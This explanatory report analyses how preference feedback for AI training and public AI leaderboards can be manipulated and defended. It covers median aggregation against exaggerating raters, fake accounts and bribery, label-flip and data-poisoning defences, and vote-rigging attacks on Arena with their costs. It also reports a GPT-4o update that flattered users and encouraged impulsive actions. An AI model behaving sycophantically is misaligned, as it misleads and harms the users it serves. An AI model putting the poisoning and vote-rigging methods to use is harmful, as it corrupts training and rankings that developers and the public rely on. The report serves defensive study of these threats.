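With 100 raters, the guarantee would be as low as 1% of the best possible value. This is a worst case based on carefully arranged preferences, and real raters may agree far more. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, confirm that the theorem still applies to voting rules learned by a neural network. But they also cite Dai and Fleisig's caution that RLHF differs from an election because it chooses among a vast range of related outputs and the model changes while people are still labelling. Developers can at least measure how often manipulation succeeds and train a rule to reduce that rate.

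An and Du warn that raters who understand how a system combines their labels can influence the outcome through their choices. MACI can't solve this by keeping the aggregation rule secret, because outsiders need to know the rule to verify a count. A developer who wants a public proof therefore has to assume that raters will study the rule too.

### Using the median instead of the mean

Some aggregation rules resist exaggeration much better than others. Suppose five raters disagree about whether answers should begin with a joke. Four like jokes and each have a weight of 1, and the fifth dislikes them and has a weight of −4.

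| Situation | Weights | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 | 0 | 1 |
| The fifth rater exaggerates | 1, 1, 1, 1, −20 | −3.2 | 1 |
| Six fake accounts join in | 1, 1, 1, 1, −20, and six more at −20 | −12.4 | −20 |

The exaggeration moves the mean from 0 to −3.2, so a developer who used the mean would stop the model from joking. The median, the middle weight when they are sorted, stays at 1.

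Kleine Buening and colleagues build their proposed method, the pessimistic median, on this idea.

1. The developer estimates each rater's weights separately from her own labels.
2. Because the estimates are uncertain, the developer gives each rater a range of weights that fit her labels.
3. The developer takes the median across raters for each feature. Different weights within the ranges give different medians, so the result is a set of possible medians.
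4. The developer judges each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and picks the policy that does best. This is the pessimistic part, and it prevents the method from relying on a lucky estimate.

Lying rarely helps under a median rule. Suppose Alice likes jokes. If the median weight is already positive, the model will joke, and she has nothing to gain. If the median is negative, her weight of 1 is already above it, so raising it to 20 does not move the median. She could move it only by pretending to dislike jokes, which would push it in the wrong direction.

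If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would always be the best policy. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, which the paper bounds with high probability:

gain from lying ≤ C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters, n the number of labels from each rater, δ the chance that the bound fails, and C a constant. κ (kappa) is lower when a rater's examples cover more of the ways the model could behave. Quadrupling the number of labels per rater would roughly halve the possible gain.

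A second bound limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of raters, k, grows. The other part is proportional to k × √(d/n), so it grows with k and shrinks with the number of labels per rater, n. Doubling the number of raters without increasing this second part takes about four times as many labels from each. This requirement suits a stable team of experienced raters better than a large crowd who each answer a few questions.

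The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The value of an answer must be a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows, whereas real reward models are neural networks that learn their own features. The developer must also be able to change each feature without affecting the others, but adding a joke, for example, also makes an answer longer. The labels must cover every kind of behaviour that a rater's lie could produce in the model, including bad behaviour, so raters would have to compare many answers that nobody wants the model to give.

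The median also does not reflect how strongly a minority feels. If the fifth rater's true weight were −6, jokes would benefit the other four raters by a total of 4 and harm the fifth by 6, so the model should not joke. The median would still be 1. Adding raters does not solve this if 80% of the population has a weight of 1 and 20% has a weight of −6. The proof that the method approaches the best policy relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of raters grows. This happens when opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in a population like this one.

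### Fake accounts, pacts and payments

The last row of the joke example shows how fake accounts can control the median. Four fakes are enough because one of the five real raters already dislikes jokes. If all five liked jokes, six fakes would be enough. The median reflects real people's ratings only if the identity checks keep fake accounts out.

A smaller group of real colluders can shift the median without fully controlling it. If 20 of 100 raters all report an extremely low weight, the median moves from the middle of the other 80 raters' opinions to about their 38th percentile. The shift is harmless when most people agree, but it can change the result when opinion is closely divided. An and Du list resistance to realistic coalitions as an open problem.

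Raters can also trade votes. Suppose Alice loves jokes and slightly dislikes emojis, Bob loves emojis and slightly dislikes jokes, and Carol slightly dislikes both. If all three vote honestly, the median vote will exclude both features. If Alice pretends to like emojis and Bob pretends to like jokes, the model will use both, which makes Alice and Bob happier and Carol less happy. But Alice would do better still by breaking the deal and voting against emojis while Bob votes for jokes. In a large panel with a secret ballot, Bob could not tell that she had done so, so he would have to trust her.

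A developer using the pessimistic median with MACI could not rely on a published count for each comparison, because estimating a rater's weights requires all of her labels together. The coordinator would have to estimate the weights and take the medians inside the proof. Estimating a few weights per rater should take much less computation than training a neural reward model, but no one appears to have built such a system.

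Some researchers try to reward honest feedback instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes payment schemes for combining several reward models when participants could gain from manipulating the training. It also describes peer prediction as a way to pay individual raters. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) calls a system that reweights workers over time truthful if workers get more long-term influence or payment by reporting honestly than by misreporting. Influence is a sensible reward for a rater who cares about the model, but neither influence nor a small bonus will stop a rater from misreporting if a briber offers more.

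### Training that tolerates false labels

The median depends on knowing who gave each label. Other methods look only at the labels and limit how far any one of them can move the model. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction to the Bradley-Terry formula for each label i. Their method is called R3M. If the rater chose answer A over answer B, the probability of that choice becomes

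P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + δ_i)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores, and δ_i is the correction (unrelated to the δ in the median's guarantee). A large δ_i lets the model treat a surprising label as an error instead of changing its scores to match. Without any limit, the model could explain away every label, so training adds a penalty of λ × |δ_i|. The penalty makes it cheapest to leave most corrections at zero.

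For example, suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 3 points below the rejected one. In ordinary training, this label pulls on the scores with a strength of 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. With λ set to 0.5, R3M gives the label a correction of 3, which reduces its pull to 0.5. Labels that agree with the current scores have a pull below 0.5 and receive no correction. False labels still have some influence, but no longer pull much harder than honest ones.

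Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two public datasets, without adding any false labels. Another AI model, Claude 3 Sonnet, compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. On dialogue, R3M won 64.1% of the comparisons, against 59.9% for standard direct preference optimization. On summaries, it won 62.1%, against 57.7%. R3M identified 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels as likely errors.

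R3M does worse when the errors are numerous and obvious. In a simulated running task, the researchers flipped the clearest comparisons, about a quarter of the total. R3M achieved 21% of the performance possible with correct rewards, and standard training achieved 9%. Both are too low to be useful. The proof that R3M recovers the true rewards also assumes that false labels become a smaller and smaller share as the dataset grows. A briber who controls a steady 1% of all labels would violate this assumption. R3M can also treat an honest minority opinion as an error, since both disagree with the model's predictions.

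*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models where errors occur instead of assuming that they are rare. It uses the content of the pair and the relationship between the two answers to estimate the probability that a label has been flipped. This may work better against bribery, because the false labels a supplement company paid for would be concentrated on supplements. However, the method assumes that people's underlying choices follow a single Bradley-Terry model, so it could still treat real disagreement as corruption.

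A more cautious approach is to ignore the labels that could do the most harm if they were false. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how much flipping each pair's label would affect training. The result does not depend on which answer the rater picked, so an attacker cannot hide a pair by changing its label. The developer estimates the largest number of labels, K, that an attacker could have flipped, and removes the K pairs with the greatest potential effect. A gentler version gives these pairs less weight instead.

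This protection discards data even when everyone is honest. If K is 500 in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the developer loses the 500 pairs whose answers differ most in ways the model can measure, and these may be among the most informative. Yang and colleagues prove their guarantees for the same simplified type of model they used in their work on attacks, and they report only preliminary tests on more complex models.

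The method also needs a believable value for K, which could come from identity checks and limits on how many labels each rater submits. If a developer is confident that no attacker controls more than five accounts and each account submits 50 labels, K is 250. Without these checks and limits, K is a guess. The rule depends only on the pairs, not the votes, so the developer could publish it before a MACI poll opens.

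### When most raters are biased

All of these methods assume that most labels are honest. A majority might be biased without any conspiracy, for example if most raters reward flattery or take the same shortcut. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) shows that training on either the mean or the median of the labels then teaches a model the wrong goal. The Dawid-Skene method, a standard technique from 1979 that judges each rater's reliability by agreement with the others, worked well in the paper's tests when 20% of raters were biased but failed in the same way when most were.

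Their alternative judges raters against a small number of facts that the developer can check independently, which they call axioms. These resemble gold questions. Every rater starts with the same weight w, and after each check the method updates it:

new w = w × e^(−η × error)

The error is the difference between the rater's answer and the known fact, and η (eta) controls how quickly the method reacts. The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose eight of ten raters are biased, their errors are larger than the honest raters' by 1 on every check, and η is 0.5. After ten checks, the biased group's share of the total weight falls from 80% to about 2.6%.

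Ghasemi and Crowley tested this with 80% of evaluators biased. In one test, an agent moved around a grid that contained a goal, lava and worthless candy. The biased evaluators praised the candy and played down the danger of the lava. In another, they rewarded a simulated hopping robot for standing still. The method recovered the right behaviour in both tests and in a simpler task where the agent repeatedly chose among ten options. It failed when every evaluator was biased. None of these tests involved a language model.

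The method depends on biased raters getting the checkable facts wrong more often than honest raters do. In the grid test, the check exposed the biased evaluators because they rated the lava at −1 when its check value was −50. If they had rated the lava truthfully and lied only about the candy, the check would not have detected them. A bribed rater could avoid detection in the same way, by answering every gold question correctly and lying only about which of two harmless supplements is better.

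Ghasemi and Crowley prove that a liar who wants to keep influence must limit the bias to about twice the noise in the checks. But they assume the checks are an unbiased, if noisy, measure of the true goal. Checks that cover only safety cannot detect lies about style or politics. Questions of value may have no fact to check, and a developer who invents one replaces the majority's opinion with its own.

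### Which threats each layer covers

Identity checks, secret ballots and robust rules protect against different things, and no single one covers every threat.

| Threat | Identity check | Secret ballot | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with many accounts | Main protection | None | Fails if there are enough fakes |
| A briber | None | Main protection, since the briber cannot check individual votes | Forces the briber to buy more votes |
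| A coercer | None | Helps raters who control their keys and can vote again unobserved | Forces the coercer to control more raters |
| Raters who trust one another | None | Little | Limits a small group, but not a majority |
| One rater who exaggerates | None | None | Main protection |
| A biased majority | None | None | Fails without independent facts to check |

The layers work best together because an attacker will choose the cheapest attack. Suppose 52 raters have a weight of 1 for some feature and 48 have a weight of −1, and a company wants the model to avoid the feature. Raters will sell a vote for $20, and a secret ballot raises the average cost of each changed vote to $200, as in the earlier bribery example. Fake accounts cost $25 each, which is what one seller asked for access to an Indian account. The table shows the cheapest successful attack of each kind.

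| Method of attack | Rule uses the mean | Rule uses the median |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery with an open ballot | $20 for one rater who exaggerates | $60 for three raters |
| Bribery with a secret ballot | $200 | $600 |
| Fake accounts | $25 for one account that exaggerates | $125 for five accounts |

With a secret ballot and the median, bribery costs $600, but the company would spend $125 on fake accounts instead. It would have to pay the full $600 only if identity checks kept those accounts out. A developer should therefore make extra accounts hard to get before spending much on the secret ballot or the median, because both assume that each account belongs to a different person. The prices are illustrative, but this order of priorities probably holds for most labelling platforms.

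## Open votes on AI models and their behaviour

Some people who judge AI models are volunteers who earn little or nothing for each answer and often care which side wins. This makes them more like voters than paid raters are, but it also means organisers usually know less about who they are.

### A public ranking with money at stake

The best-known open vote is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes and ranks the models by score. Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users when it adopted its current name.

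Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now also sells detailed evaluations to AI companies. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) puts its annualised revenue at $100 million. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that leaderboard rankings affect which models people use and which companies get publicity and funding. Companies therefore have a reason to want more votes for their models.

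The top scores are very close. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). On this scale, a two-point lead means voters would prefer Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 about 50.3% of the time. The article treats a gap this small as a tie.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how many votes could close the gap. If a model has n votes, one more loss to an equally rated opponent lowers its score by about 347/n points. Assuming all other scores stayed the same, about 160 extra losses would have brought Claude Fable 5 level with second place. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM found an even narrower margin in an older set of 57,477 votes, where deleting two was enough to change the leader. An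 attacker can add votes but can't delete other people's.

### How many false votes it takes

To favour a model, an attacker first has to recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained a simple classifier on the words that each model uses in reply to a chosen prompt. It distinguished the target model from others with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models tested. A company promoting its own model could do this more easily by logging the model's answers and looking for a match.

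Huang and colleagues then simulated attacks using about 1.7 million real votes. Their attacker votes only when the target model seems to be one of the two being compared, so most conversations end without a vote.

| Target model | Change in rank | False votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
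| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to raise a target model's rank using conversations in which it does not appear. If the target ranks just below model B, for example, an attacker can vote for a weak model over B, which lowers B's score and may let the target overtake it. With 20,000 conversations, voting only on the target's own contests raised it by about four places on average, while voting on every contest raised it by about ten. The target rose at least five places even when it never appeared.

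Those figures are for an attacker who always knows which models are competing. In a smaller simulation of 25 models, where the attacker used a classifier to guess the models, the average gain was five places with the full voting history and three with only the public scores.

Fleisig and colleagues reduced the attack to a rule that needs almost no computation. The attacker votes for the target model if it appears, and otherwise for the worse model. In a set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, false votes equal to less than 2% of the total could often raise a model by two or three places. False votes equal to 10% raised some models by 15 places.

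They also describe two attacks that require no dishonest votes. Bradley-Terry scores behave like a Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose 45 voters prefer A to B and 55 prefer B to A, so B wins. A's supporters then nominate C, a slightly worse copy of A.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
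| 45 | A, C, B | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| 55 | B, A, C | 55 | 110 | 0 |
| Total | | 145 | 110 | 45 |

A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. In the Arena data, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised one model from 19th place to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven places.

The other attack works because Arena users write their own prompts. If a model is unusually good at Amharic, its supporters can ask all their questions in Amharic and vote honestly. Combining false votes, added models and chosen prompts moved some models up by as many as 45 places.

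### Arena's defences

Huang and colleagues reported their attack to the site in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and a filter for answers in which a model gives its name. The developers were adding logins and further bot tests. At the time, they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 if there were no defences, with nearly all of the money spent on training the classifier. Rejecting repeated prompts would force the attacker to prepare a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. The 45,000 conversations needed to move from second place to first would then cost about $99,000. A company that can match answers against its own logs would avoid this expense.

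In September 2025 the site also began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The filter targets arbitrary votes as well as malicious ones. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model's ranking can shift by up to five places when 10% of votes are adversarial or low-quality.

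Attackers can avoid detection by imitating normal voting. Huang and colleagues could detect an attacker who chose randomly whenever the target model was absent, but not one who followed the public ranking in those cases. They suggest showing users a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copies it can be detected. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a strong expectation about which model would win. Their attack still gained at least six places, and such a filter also discards honest votes for the unexpected winner.

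In June 2026, Arena introduced an agent ranking that also uses signals such as file downloads and repeated requests, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. To influence this ranking, an attacker would have to imitate a user's whole session instead of just casting a vote. Since May, the main rankings have included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into contests between two models. Having more votes reduces the effect of each false one.

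Some companies may gain an advantage without any attack. A study of 2 million contests, published by Cohere, itself an AI developer, concluded that private testing and more frequent appearances favoured certain providers. In *Our Response*, Arena disputes parts of the study and says that the site shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the user experience.

Private testing can raise a model's score through luck alone. A score based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of ten identical models would score about 17 points above their true level on average. That is more than the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site marks such a score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release, which should remove most of the gain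 from luck.

### Would MACI help Arena?

Arena makes it easy for people to prove how they voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names immediately after each vote, so a voter can take a screenshot for a briber. Arena also publishes some of its data, including prompts, pairings and votes, so a voter could put an agreed phrase in the prompt for the briber to search for later. MACI would let the voter replace the vote shown in the screenshot, but Arena would also have to stop publishing prompts alongside individual votes.

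An attacker rarely needs to buy votes on AI models. An AI company's employees already want their company's model to win, and one person with a script can vote from many accounts. As with paid raters, a secret ballot would help little until extra accounts were expensive. Even then, an attacker might hire real users, which Huang and colleagues concede could avoid detection.

MACI would also be awkward to run at Arena's scale. It gives each key a fixed voting budget, which doesn't fit Arena's policy of letting people vote as often as they like. Constantin reports that Arena has collected more than 10 million votes. Posting them on Ethereum would have cost about as much in fees as making 15 million simple payments.

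A public proof of the count is more attractive, because Arena earns money from companies that it ranks. But the proof would have to cover the filter for suspicious votes, and publishing the filter's rules would help attackers avoid it. Buterin described a similar dilemma in a 2024 essay on crypto and AI, where nobody can verify a secret model but attackers can practise on an open one. An independent auditor with access to the votes and the filter would be a simpler solution.

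Arena could also limit each person's daily votes and delay revealing the models' names, though the reveal is probably one reason people vote. Assigning some prompts at random would prevent a model's supporters from choosing questions that favour it. A ranking based on those prompts would reflect real use less closely, so it would work better as a check on the main ranking than as a replacement.

These votes can affect training as well as reputations. Arena shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. A company that trains on the data could therefore be using data that someone else has manipulated.

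### Thumbs-up buttons and the flattering chatbot

Feedback buttons can distort training even when every user is honest. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

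OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Changes to the model's memory and training data may also have contributed.

A useful signal can become harmful when it gets too much weight. For example, an honest answer might score 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

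| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

Above a weight of 0.8, training favours flattery, although no user has lied.

OpenAI tested the update by collecting more feedback of the same kind from a small group of users. They seemed to like the update, so the test did not reveal the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

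OpenAI's account doesn't mention any attack. A secret ballot would not have helped, because the users were reporting what they liked at that moment. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The remedies were to measure sycophancy directly and give the ratings less influence.

A supplement company, for example, could still try to manipulate these buttons by paying users to approve every answer that recommends its pills, or by running fake accounts to do so. MACI is a poor fit because product feedback has no closing time or published count, and the developer already has the conversations.

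Choosing users at random would be cheaper and probably more effective. Suppose the company controls 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million accounts. If 20,000 other people rate answers about supplements in a month, the company's accounts can supply a third of the ratings. If the developer instead asks 20,000 randomly chosen accounts to compare two such answers, only about two of those accounts will belong to the company. The developer would need to follow up with people who ignore the request, or the company's accounts would be overrepresented among those who reply.

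### Asking the public what the rules should be

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They invited about 1,000 American adults to say what rules an AI model should follow. A survey company recruited the participants to reflect the wider population. Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a list of principles and used it to train an experimental model.

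Polis looks for groups of people who vote alike, then favours statements that have support in every group. For each statement, its measure of "group-aware consensus" multiplies together one number from each group:

(number who agree + 1) / (number who vote + 2)

Suppose one group has 700 people and another has 300. Statement X has support from 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one, or 75.5% of everyone. Statement Y has 70% support in both. A simple majority count would rank X first, but Polis ranks Y first, with a score of about 0.49 to X's 0.29.

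This protects minorities from a large organised group, but it can also give a small organised group a veto. Suppose two groups each support a statement by 90%, for a score of about 0.81. Sixty people then coordinate all their votes so closely that the software treats them as a third group. If all of them reject the statement, the third number is 1/62 and the score falls to about 0.013. In a panel of 1,000, 6% of the members would have blocked a rule that nearly everyone else wanted. The attack would largely fail if the software placed the sixty in one of the larger groups. (In the 2023 experiment, it found two groups.)

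The main protection is recruitment, because outsiders can't simply sign up. A company that wanted sixty friendly participants would have to infiltrate the survey firm's pool of respondents or find the people the firm had invited. If the company advertised a bribe to anyone with an invitation, it would want proof of how they voted. Polis can export a table of each participant's votes, and a distinctive pattern in that table could serve as proof.

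MACI suits this setting better than it suits Arena because the panel has a known list of members, a closing date and a manageable number of votes. Posting 38,252 messages would cost about as much as 57,000 simple payments on Ethereum. The coordinator would have to find the opinion groups and calculate the consensus scores inside the proof, then publish only the scores.

Few people would pay to influence a panel that the developer is free to ignore. Anthropic decided how to merge similar statements and word the final principles, and a proof that the votes were counted correctly would not cover those choices. OpenAI kept similar discretion in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people worldwide to rank model answers and compared the results with its own rules for model behaviour. For advisory panels like these, random recruitment and a promise not to publish individual voting records should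 be enough protection against bribery. If a panel's decision were binding, for example on whether a chatbot may recommend particular products, the bribes could be large enough to justify MACI.

### A jury that steers AI models

Deep Funding, which Buterin and others launched in late 2024, is meant to divide money among the open-source projects that Ethereum depends on. It combines a small human jury with a competition between AI models. The projects have tens of thousands of links between them, too many for people to assess individually. Buterin uses Deep Funding as an example in a 2025 essay that compares AI to an engine and human judgement to a steering wheel.

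1. Contestants submit AI models that give every project a weight, which represents its share of the credit for the software built on it.
2. Jurors compare a small sample of projects. They say which of two contributed more to a third, and by what multiple.
3. The organisers score each model by how closely its weights match the jurors' answers.
4. The best-matching models determine how to divide the money.

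As with a reward model, a few human judgements determine many others. If a model gives projects A and B the weights w_A and w_B, and a juror says that A contributed m times as much as B, the model's error on that comparison is

(log(w_A / w_B) − log m)²

Minimising squared errors makes exaggeration profitable. Suppose four jurors say that A contributed twice as much as B, and a fifth, bribed by A's developers, says 1,000 times as much. The ratio that best fits all five answers is about 6.9. If A and B share $10,000 in that ratio, the bribed answer raises A's share from about $6,670 to $8,740. The developers could pay the juror $1,000 and still profit. Using the median answer would leave the ratio at 2.

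Bribery is therefore a more realistic danger here than on Arena. The people who would benefit are easy to identify, the jury is small, and each answer can affect how money is distributed. Hiding the jurors' votes makes sense, but publishing their answers for contestants to train on would reveal a juror's vote on any pair that only that juror judged.

Even the contestants' scores can reveal a hidden answer. Suppose the organisers show each model's exact total error while the contest is open. A briber submits two models that differ only in the ratio they give for A and B. If x₁ and x₂ are the logarithms of those ratios, and E₁ and E₂ are the total errors, then

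log m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − (E₁ − E₂) / (2(x₁ − x₂))

If only one juror judged that pair, the briber knows the exact answer, and MACI's key changes would not hide it. The organisers could prevent this by assigning several jurors to each scored pair, using the median, and releasing rounded scores only after the contest closes. With a few dozen jurors, an independent administrator who collected the answers privately and let jurors revise them could provide most of MACI's protection. MACI would be worth the extra work if the competing projects didn't trust any administrator to count honestly.
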